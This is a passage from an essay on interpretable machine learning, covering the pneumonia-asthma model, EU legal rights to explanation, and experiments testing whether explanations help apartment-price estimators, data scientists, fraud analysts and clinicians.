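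Aircraft collision avoidance is a harder case. Its errors can kill hundreds of people, so it can go without explanations only if it is well validated. It is a good candidate in some ways, because its main objective, keeping aircraft apart, is easy to measure, and engineers can simulate huge numbers of encounters. An explanation would also be of little use to a pilot who has seconds to climb or descend.

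But validation covers only the conditions someone thought to include. In July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. The collision avoidance system had instructed one crew to climb, but an air traffic controller had told them to descend, and they followed the controller. The system's instruction was correct. The procedures did not make it clear enough whom to obey, and the remedy was a clearer rule that pilots should follow the system. Displaying a reason for the instruction might have helped the crew choose, but a rule is quicker to apply.

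The exemption is therefore reasonable for pilots during an encounter. It is less convincing for the engineers who certify the system or investigate an accident, because they have time to study an explanation and need to know where the validation might no longer apply. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021) noted in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability* that the airline industry's established safety guidelines and tests sometimes turn out to be incomplete.

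### The pneumonia model

The best-known example of an explanation exposing a gap comes from an American research project of the mid-1990s, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients.

The most accurate models were neural networks. They reached an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

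The researchers asked the project's doctors about the rule. Caruana (2017) reports in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals regarded them as high-risk and usually admitted them, often straight to intensive care. This early care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

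The model had therefore learned the answer to the wrong question. The records could tell it the first of these probabilities, but the hospital needed the second:

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{features},\ \text{usual care}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(\text{death} \mid \text{features},\ \text{care at home})$$

Suppose that 11% of all pneumonia patients die, that 5% of those with asthma die after intensive care, and that 25% of those with asthma would die at home. A model trained on the records predicts a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma and recommends sending them home.

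Accuracy tests could not catch this, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. About 5% of the asthma patients in the test data would have died too, so the model's low estimate would have looked correct. Raising the estimate to 25% would have made the test score worse. Data on more patients would only have made the 5% estimate more precise, so the problem was incompleteness, not uncertainty.

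The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have repaired the networks, for example by retraining them without asthma patients, but they worried about what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could correct this by changing a single weight.

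Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a more flexible readable model. It adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death, and each $f_j$ is a graph that a doctor can look at. The model had 56 such terms. The researchers trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. It reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so in this case using a readable model did not reduce accuracy.

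The graphs showed the asthma pattern again, along with others that the project had missed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana later added heart disease to the list. These patients may also have received earlier and more aggressive care. The heart rate graph had a strange shape, which led the researchers to discover that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The records apparently listed every normal rate as zero.

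Once doctors know about a bad pattern, they can edit it out of a model of this kind. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a tool for this. In its example, the user gives asthma patients an average risk and smooths out a sudden rise in risk at about age 86, which might have led a hospital to underestimate the risk to slightly younger patients. Deleting asthma from the data before training is less reliable, presumably because the model could learn the same pattern from related features such as wheezing.

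These edits rely on judgement because the data can't show what the asthma patients' risk would have been at home. *Interpretability, Then What?* calls the average risk a conservative choice because the true risk may well be higher.

Caruana thinks that anyone might question the asthma rule, even without medical training. But to see that it was an error, a clinician had to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, that hospitals had given patients with both conditions special care, and that the new model would help decide who received such care. An insurer that wants to predict deaths under existing care, by contrast, should keep the rule, because it makes the predictions more accurate.

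### Testing the premises

The argument assumes that people cannot write down everything they want, but with more effort they could write down more of it. The cholesterol system's designers could measure whether patients take their drugs and add this to the objective. The pneumonia researchers could have specified from the start that they wanted each patient's risk at home. Defenders of the argument can accept this because they need only a weaker premise, that people often leave something out and cannot tell when their list is complete.

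The premise about testing depends on what counts as a test. The pneumonia project planned a clinical trial, and a trial of the neural networks might well have revealed the asthma problem through the deaths of patients sent home. The explanation revealed it earlier, but there may have been other safe ways to find it. If the records showed who went to intensive care, the researchers could have listed the patients whom the model rated low-risk but doctors had treated as emergencies. People with asthma would probably have stood out, without anyone having to read the model or suspect asthma beforehand.

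A causal study might have worked even better. Anyone who asked how treatment had affected the outcomes would have realised that the records could be misleading for every group that received special care, including patients with asthma, chest pain or heart disease. Someone reading the model has to notice each of these patterns separately. Sending some asthma patients home at random to test the effect of treatment would be unethical, as Caruana (2017) pointed out in a set of slides. Without an experiment, researchers would have to make assumptions about why doctors treated patients differently. But even if they couldn't answer the causal question, asking it would have alerted them to the problem with the records.

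Kim and Doshi-Velez accept that explanations have rivals. They compare several ways of holding a system to account, and some of these require no understanding of the model. The methods have different blind spots:

| Method | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a model or an explanation | Faults that nobody was looking for | Small disparities spread over many decisions; faults that look reasonable |
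| Measuring performance before and after release | Small disparities that add up; a rise in the error rate | Harm to a group that nobody thought to record |
| Guaranteeing a property by design, for example that a higher income never lowers a credit score | Any breach of that property, as long as the assumptions behind the guarantee hold | Everything the guarantee does not cover |

Somebody has to choose what a test measures, but an explanation can draw attention to something nobody had chosen to measure. This is probably the best reply to the objection that more testing would work better. Kim and Doshi-Velez give the example of an image model meant to detect cash machines. If a heatmap highlights the person standing in front of the machine, a viewer can see that something may be wrong.

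The premise that explanations make gaps visible is the weakest of the three, because an explanation can leave a gap out. In the 1990s, the readable rules included the asthma pattern but not the patterns for chest pain and heart disease. If the researchers had fixed the asthma problem in the neural networks and taken the rest of the rules as a sign that the networks had no other problems, they would have put other patients at risk.

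Explanations can also falsely reassure people. Kim and Doshi-Velez cite a 2018 finding that many heatmap methods produced similar pictures for a trained network and one with random weights. They think researchers took so long to notice this partly because the heatmaps showed what people expected to see. Even an accurate explanation may not help, since experiments have found that seeing how a model works can make people worse at noticing its mistakes.

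Another objection is that readers cannot spot a fault if they don't have the relevant criterion in mind. Something odd in an explanation may bring the criterion to mind, as the heart-rate graph did when nobody had set out to check how the hospital recorded normal values. But something looks odd only if it conflicts with what the reader already knows. The asthma rule stood out because people already thought of asthma as dangerous. When Caruana and colleagues saw the risk jump at 86, they could not tell whether doctors treated patients over 85 differently or the model had made a mistake. If the pattern had involved an unfamiliar blood test, perhaps nobody would have questioned it.

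The argument therefore supports explanations only in some cases. An explanation is worth having before release when the objective may be incomplete and errors have serious consequences, provided that it is faithful and its readers know both the subject and how people will use the system. It should supplement tests and causal questions, since each can reveal faults that the others miss.

### A legal right to an explanation

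Doshi-Velez and Kim also gave a legal reason for urgency, writing that European Union law would require explanations by 2018 from algorithms whose decisions "significantly affect" people. They meant the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect that year. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman had read it as creating a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that no such right existed, because the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble, which is not binding. The binding text entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions.

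The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, has since largely sided with those who saw a right to an explanation in the GDPR. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the GDPR gives people in this position "a genuine right to an explanation".

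The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the woman understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A bank that disclosed every weight in its neural network would therefore fail this test. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the woman how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the company cites trade secrets, it must still show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the woman may see, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release about the judgment.

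Unlike the argument about incompleteness, the legal right is based on the judges' view that people should be able to contest decisions about themselves, whether or not the explanation reveals a flaw in the model's objective.

The EU's AI Act adds another right, which the European Commission's *Article 86* page lists among the law's remedies. It covers decisions that significantly affect a person and are based on output from certain high-risk systems, so it can apply even when a human makes the final decision. The person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*.

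The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, but not Article 86, so on a plain reading the right already applies. The right may have little effect for now, because the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk were also postponed, and the Act will generally cover systems introduced before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that.

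## Why explanations have to be tested on people

An explanation can reveal a gap in a model's objective only if its readers understand it and notice what is odd. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to test in experiments whether readers do. Under their definition, interpretability is partly an effect on people, so someone has to measure that effect if designers cannot reliably guess it by looking at their own tools.

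The argument for testing explanations on people applies to claims that a tool's output will help people understand a model better or make better decisions with it. People also want explanations to match the model, and a computer can often check that without a reader.

The case for testing explanations on people also depends on the factual premise that designers' intuitions are unreliable. If designers could tell by looking whether an explanation works, experiments would be unnecessary. One reason to doubt their intuitions is that people who build a tool already know what it is supposed to show. Results also tend to look obvious afterwards, so a fair test of intuition requires researchers to write down what they expect before they collect data. Many now do this by preregistering their studies, which means filing the hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

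### Four experiments on apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who treat interpretability as a latent property, ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in all. They first reported them in 2018 and published the final version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* in 2021. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a model. In its simpler version, the model was a formula with two features:

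$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000$$

The other version had eight features, including the number of bedrooms, the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. For each version, some participants could see the model's weights and others could not, which made four groups. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. The researchers gave both versions the same weights for bathrooms and floor area, rounded the predictions to the nearest $100,000, and used apartments for which the two versions agreed, with one exception. Differences between the four groups therefore had to come from how the model was presented, not how good it was.

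The first experiment had 1,250 participants. They practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict ($u_m$), saw its actual prediction ($m$), and gave their own estimate of the price ($u_a$). If $a$ is the price the apartment really sold for, three quantities describe how they did:

$$\text{simulation error} = |m-u_m|, \qquad \text{deviation} = |m-u_a|, \qquad \text{prediction error} = |a-u_a|$$

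These are the averages for the first ten apartments, which had ordinary layouts:

| Model shown | Simulation error | Deviation from the model | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
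| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

The researchers correctly predicted that people would find the two-feature model with visible weights easiest to simulate. But with eight features, people who could see the weights guessed the model's output less accurately than people who could not.

People strayed from the clear two-feature model by almost as much as from the hidden eight-feature one, although the researchers had also predicted that they would follow the clear model more closely. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a small benefit but probably not a large one. People would have made smaller errors by following the model, whose average error on these apartments was about $180,000, well below that of any group.

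The last two apartments were included to test whether people would notice when the formula made a bad prediction. One, which the researchers invented, had three bathrooms and one bedroom in 726 square feet. The formula priced it at $1,516,000, compared with $816,000 if it had only one bathroom. A person can see that the layout is strange, but the formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless. Psychologists call this the broken-leg problem, after the example of a model that predicts someone's trips to the cinema. Even if the model is usually accurate, people should ignore its prediction when they learn that the person has a broken leg.

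Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report that they expected visible weights to help people catch the mistake, although they had registered only the hypothesis that the groups would differ here. Instead, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction (p = 0.003, meaning that a gap this large would be very unlikely if seeing the weights made no difference).

The other trap was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model valued it at $1.19 million. The four groups' estimates differed from the model's by about the same amount, but people who could see the model's weights ended up further from the true price. People who had no model came closer to the true price than people who had one.

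In the second experiment, the researchers divided all prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused people from elsewhere. The main results were the same with 750 new participants.

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, used another measure of how far people follow a model, called weight of advice. Participants gave a first estimate $u_1$, saw the model's prediction $m$, and gave a final estimate $u_2$:

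$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Someone who moves from $900,000 to $1 million after the model predicts $1.1 million has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Again, people did not follow the clear two-feature model significantly more than the hidden eight-feature one. It also made no difference whether the hidden model was labelled "Model" or "Human Expert". But this time, seeing the model's weights did not make people worse at correcting its large mistakes.

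### Were people overloaded?

Participants in the third experiment estimated all twelve prices before they saw any model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons why this might have removed the harm. The first was information overload. A screen full of weights may distract people from an odd layout, but these participants had already studied the layouts. The second was anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have already considered. In the first two experiments, that number was their own guess at the model's prediction. People who saw the weights could guess the model's inflated price more accurately, so their anchor may have been higher.

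The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, removed the guessing step and with it that anchor. Half the participants also saw a warning above the strange apartments, which told them that the mix of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and that they should take this into account. If visible weights did harm by distracting people from the layout, the warning should have closed the gap between the groups. The average estimates were:

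| Apartment | Model's prediction | Weights visible | Weights hidden | Weights visible, with warning | Weights hidden, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three bathrooms, 726 square feet | $1.5 million | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| Three bathrooms, 350 square feet | $1.1 million | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

For the larger apartment, people who saw the weights took about $70,000 off the model's price, compared with $180,000 for people who did not. With the warning, both groups took off about $230,000. For the smaller apartment, the groups still differed by $50,000 with the warning, but the difference was not statistically significant.

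Anchoring on the displayed guess cannot fully explain the harm, because the harm returned when no guess was on the screen. Overload fits the results, but so does the possibility that people noticed the three bathrooms and concluded from the displayed $350,000 apiece that the price was justified. A warning to take the layout into account would counteract either problem. The researchers did not record where people looked or ask them to think aloud, which might have helped separate the two explanations.

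Visible weights did help the researchers, who designed the traps by reading the formula and seeing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They were looking for faults and had plenty of time, whereas the participants were pricing one apartment after another. Whether transparency helps people find mistakes may therefore depend on what else they are doing.

### Data scientists and their tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied professionals rather than laypeople. They watched eleven data scientists at a large technology company explore a model that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six participants had a model made of one curve per feature, the type that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, and five had SHAP charts of a black-box model. Caruana also worked on this study.

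The researchers had asked other data scientists about common problems in their work and built six of these problems into the task. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, just as data scientists sometimes fill in missing values with the average. This produced a spike in the age chart, which only four of the eleven participants questioned. One participant wrote: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

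On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. They still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Some saw charts with labels rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but did not rate it significantly less ready for use. About two thirds of all participants rated its readiness favourably. Depending on the chart, only 2% to 6% could accurately explain what the scores on its axis meant, and many mistook the scores for the model's predictions. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) lists other misreadings in the research literature, such as concluding that a model is fair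 because a protected characteristic has an attribution of zero.

In the 2020 study, people who had worked with machine learning for longer gave lower ratings for readiness. Participants also read the curves more accurately than the SHAP charts. But everyone had a tool, so the study could not show whether they would have done better without one.

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added that comparison in a preregistered follow-up, *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They gave 119 practitioners similar census data with two planted errors. The control group had an ordinary model and had to inspect it with their own code and some hints. People with ready-made charts spent a fifth as much time on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17% less accurate.

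The researchers had predicted lower accuracy with the charts, partly because of the 2020 results. They had also predicted that interactive tools, which let users change an input and see how the prediction changes, would make people think harder and answer more accurately. The interactive tools did not help, and people found them more effort to use. Earlier experiments had improved the researchers' intuitions about familiar tools but not about new ones.

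Kaur and colleagues attribute the results to satisficing, which means settling for an answer that seems good enough. This explanation fits the short times, and it means the charts may have encouraged people to stop early more than they misled them. A company might accept somewhat less accuracy for work done five times faster, but it can learn that it is making this trade only by running an experiment.

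### Random explanations as a control

A person can do well on a task for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Drug trials deal with a similar problem by giving some patients a placebo. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, also used a placebo control when they tested explanations of models that predict Airbnb listing prices.

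They recruited 796 crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. Each worker made ten choices between two models, trying to pick the one that would be more accurate in the real world. The researchers had trained one model on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles, and they tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was better. For each model, workers saw a bar chart of the features that supposedly mattered most. The bars showed SHAP scores, the weights of one of two kinds of linear model (ridge and lasso regression), or random numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct choices:

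| Explanation | 19 numeric features | Eight further features added | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5 | 60.2 | 54.8 |
| Ridge regression weights | 55.1 | 46.7 | 50.9 |
| Lasso regression weights | 54.1 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
| SHAP scores | 52.6 | 69.5 | 61.6 |

Random numbers contain no information about the models, so workers shown them should choose correctly 50% of the time. With the added features, they chose correctly 60% of the time. The screen also displayed each model's error on the current listing, and Dinu and colleagues think these workers may have chosen the model with the smaller error, although the instructions told them not to. That rule would have been right for five of the ten listings in the first version and six of the ten in the second, very close to the workers' actual results.

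The real explanations should be compared with the placebo as well as with chance. With the added features, SHAP's 69.5% was almost 20 points above chance but only about nine points above the placebo's random numbers. The ridge weights did about 13 points worse than the random numbers, so a real explanation can be less useful than a meaningless one. With the original 19 features, no explanation beat the placebo by more than six points.

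The researchers also varied the number of features each chart showed, from one to nineteen, and found no evidence that this mattered. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had found that fewer features could make a model easier to simulate. These results are compatible because someone can predict what a model will do without knowing whether it is accurate.

True explanations can also mislead. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (July 2026), Correll, Havens and Nourani reported an experiment with crowd workers on a system that predicted whether candidates would pass the bar exam. Adding accurate but irrelevant or superfluous details to the system's explanations gave people unjustified trust in the model, even when it was blatantly discriminatory. Checking that each detail was correct would not have revealed this problem.

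A few experiments cannot establish how often designers guess wrong, and researchers may be more likely to publish surprising results. But testing is worthwhile even if intuition is usually right. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues guessed correctly about simulation but not about the correction of mistakes, and nothing in their reasoning beforehand indicated which guess was wrong.

### Objections to human studies

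The most practical objection is that testing explanations on people takes time, money and ethics approval. Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted that these demands may put even a simple study beyond a machine-learning researcher's resources. But paying participants can be cheap. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid between $1.00 and $2.50 per person, or about $7,300 for all four experiments, not counting the platform's fees or the researchers' time. Kaur and colleagues gave each person in their 2020 survey a $20 gift card, or about $4,000 for the 197 people whose answers they used. Studies with doctors or judges would cost far more.

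Doshi-Velez and Kim allowed for formal measures in place of human studies when a method is still immature or when an experiment would be unethical. A researcher with no budget can also reasonably put off a study. But researchers who haven't tested a tool on people should claim less for it, and they aren't justified in saying that people understand it.

Others object that crowd workers are unlike the people who will use a model, and that some may lie about who they are. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reply that they assigned people to groups at random, so each group should contain about the same share of dishonest or careless workers. This protects the comparison between groups but does not show that a loan officer would react the same way as a crowd worker.

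How much this matters depends on the claim. If a designer says that showing a model's weights helps anyone spot its mistakes, an experiment in which it hinders crowd workers refutes the claim. If the designer says that it helps experienced loan officers, the same experiment only casts doubt on the claim, and a good result with crowd workers would only weakly support it. The studies of data scientists show that professional experience does not prevent people from misreading explanations, although it seems to make them more cautious.

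The most serious worry is that people prefer a plausible explanation to a faithful one, meaning one that reflects what the model does. Suppose a loan model relies only on the external risk estimate, but people are told that it relies on missed payments. Many people would find this explanation convincing, because missed payments are an obvious reason to refuse a loan, and they might well rate it above a true one.

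This is a good objection to asking people for their opinions of an explanation, but it is much weaker against measuring their performance. Suppose the researchers instead ask people to predict the model's decisions for twenty applicants, eight of whom have a good external estimate and several missed payments, or the reverse. Anyone who believes the false explanation will get those eight wrong.

The test works only because it includes those eight applicants. If every applicant with a poor estimate had also missed payments, the false explanation would produce a perfect score. The apartment experiments had the same weakness until the researchers added the traps. With only the ten ordinary apartments, they would have missed that seeing the model's weights could make people worse at correcting its large mistakes.

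## Testing with real users on the real task

An experiment on crowd workers is weak evidence about loan officers, so a bank that wants to know whether a tool helps its officers has to test it on them. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this application-grounded evaluation. The intended users do all or part of their real task with the explanation, and researchers measure how well they do it. For example, homework hints should help students do better on a later test. Other explanations might help people find more errors, discover new facts or discriminate less.

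### Designing the experiment

Suppose the bank wants to test SHAP scores. It needs a task in which it can tell good decisions from bad ones, so it might hide the outcomes of past loans and ask officers to decide again whether to lend. The bank knows outcomes only for people it lent to, so the test leaves out everyone it refused and doesn't quite match the officers' real job.

The participants should be officers who make these decisions for a living. If there are enough of them, researchers can randomly choose which officers see explanations. If there are only a few, every officer has to work under every condition, and researchers randomly choose which applications come with an explanation. A study with so few officers can show whether explanations helped those particular officers, but it gives little idea of how others would react.

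The researchers also have to decide what counts as doing better. Officers might make fewer bad loans, refuse fewer good applicants or work faster, and an explanation can improve one of these while making another worse.

A study can't show whether explanations help unless it also tests the predictions without them. In a 2018 experiment, five anaesthesiologists reviewed records of past operations for signs that a patient's blood oxygen would fall too low. They did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than on their own. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, object that nobody saw the predictions without the explanations, so the predictions alone may account for the improvement. The bank therefore needs at least three conditions: the application alone, the application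 with the model's prediction, and the application with the prediction and an explanation. Random scores could serve as a placebo, as in the Airbnb experiment.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a comparison with explanations written by people. At the bank, an experienced officer could write a short note on each application for colleagues to use. They call this baseline important without saying why, but it would help in interpreting a failure. If the notes improve decisions and the SHAP scores do not, the bank should look for a better method. If the notes don't help either, explanations may have little to offer on this task. The notes set a standard only for usefulness, because an officer can give reasons for refusing a loan but cannot report what a neural network computed.

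Experts' time is expensive, so Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow experts to do a simpler or partial version of the task. This shortens the experiment and may attract more volunteers. Loan officers, for example, could spend two minutes on a summary of each application instead of half an hour on the full file. But whoever wrote the summary has already picked out what matters, which an explanation might have helped the officers do.

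### Two experiments with fraud analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts. The analysts review purchases from an online retailer, which uses a random forest to score each purchase's fraud risk. The system automatically approves most low-scoring purchases and rejects high-scoring ones, so the analysts mainly see the uncertain cases.

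Jesus and colleagues picked the purchases so that half were fraudulent. Participants first reviewed 200 purchases using only the transaction details, then 200 with the model's score as well, and finally 900 with the score and an explanation, 300 for each of three methods. The methods were SHAP; LIME, which makes small changes to a case and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores; and TreeInterpreter, which works only for models made of decision trees. Every explanation listed the six most influential features, in red if they raised the risk and in green if they lowered it.

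| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Legitimate purchases rejected | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Transaction and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |

The score made the analysts about 25% faster, but their accuracy fell to 51%, roughly the level of chance. Adding explanations seemed to raise accuracy again by five to nine points. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described this gain as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues had tested it and found that it was not. The experiment was designed to detect differences of 15 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

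In 2022, Amarasinghe and colleagues ran another study with the same retailer, analysts and explanation methods but made the work more realistic. They kept the true fraud rate among reviewed purchases, which was 15%. Analysts could now pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, as they can in their normal work. Each condition had 500 purchases. The study included two placebo explanations, one made of random features and one made of irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the transaction's time stamp.

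The researchers also replaced accuracy with a measure of lost revenue. They estimated that a customer who makes a legitimate purchase will later spend three times as much again, so approving the purchase is worth four times its price. Rejecting it carries a 50% risk of losing the sale and a 10% risk of losing the later business, for an expected loss of 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the price. Approving a fraud costs three times the price, including penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud. If $R$ is the total price of the legitimate purchases that analysts rejected, $F$ that of the frauds they approved, and $L$ that of all legitimate purchases, then

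$$\text{share of revenue lost} = \frac{0.8R + 3F}{4L}$$

Missing a $100 fraud therefore costs $300, and rejecting a legitimate $100 purchase costs $80. Amarasinghe and colleagues set some of these weights after the experiment by talking with the analysts, so the measure is approximate. They counted every purchase passed to a senior colleague as a correct decision that took ten extra minutes.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Correct decisions | Frauds caught |
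|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Transaction and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

This time the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. About 22 of the 28 seconds it saved came from passing fewer cases to senior colleagues. None of the explanations significantly changed the revenue lost, and the analysts were significantly slower with SHAP or TreeInterpreter than with the score alone. The placebos did about as well as the real explanations. Yet the analysts felt better informed with real explanations and were sure of their decisions more often (36% of the time with LIME, compared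 with 24% with only the score).

Accuracy was a poor indicator of revenue. With LIME, the analysts made the most correct decisions and lost the most money, although neither difference from the score-alone condition was significant. Approving every purchase would have been correct 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. If all purchases had the same price, this policy would have lost about 13% of revenue.

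From the 2021 results, the retailer might have concluded that the score harmed decisions and that explanations repaired some of the damage, but from the 2022 results it would have concluded that the score helped and explanations wasted time. The new measure can't fully explain the difference, because the score's effect on accuracy also reversed. The fraud rate is a likelier cause. In 2021 the analysts approved about three quarters of the purchases, even though half were fraudulent. Approving that many would be sensible if fraud were rare, but here it was bound to produce many errors. However, Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, and the fall in accuracy in 2021 was only weakly significant (p = 0.08), so that fall may have been due to chance.

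The second experiment also had problems. A realistic fraud rate left only about 75 frauds in each condition. Analysts caught 49% of them with the score alone and about 39% with explanations, a drop that would matter to a retailer, but there were too few frauds to tell whether it was real. The conditions also ran in a fixed order, with the placebos last, and the share of purchases analysts approved rose from 72% at the start to about 86% at the end. The analysts may have become more lenient over time, or better at ignoring explanations.

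Neither experiment included explanations written by people, so it is unclear whether these methods were poor or whether no explanation would have helped with such uncertain cases. The analysts wanted to know how each explanation fitted their team's past decisions and how accurate similar explanations had been.

### Recent studies of clinicians

Medical experiments have often found the same pattern, that a prediction helps and an explanation adds little. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Each judged 65 images without help from the model, 65 with its prediction, and 65 with a prediction and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the image with similar parts of the model's training images.

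The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the predictions and to 14.3 with the explanations, but the difference between 15.7 and 14.3 was not significant. The model's own error was 9.4 days, so there was room for further improvement.

Individual results varied widely around the averages. With explanations, one participant went from agreeing with the model on 49% of images to 98%, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some became less accurate. Neither experience nor anything else the researchers had recorded beforehand predicted who would benefit. Participants who found the explanations helpful did tend to improve, unlike the fraud analysts, who became more confident without making better decisions. Although the participants were experts, the task differed from their usual work, because clinicians normally work out the age from measurements and had no training in judging it by eye.

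In another experiment, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. According to the 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, they were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% when heatmaps were added. Again, only the gain from the predictions was significant.

A larger study did find a benefit. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases each, with a short description and at least one scan. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.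 Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (p = 0.040).

Part of the 7.2-point advantage may have come from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%. The advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every version or wrong in every version, the difference was about four points and not statistically significant. This comparison used fewer cases and left out those where the kind of output mattered most.

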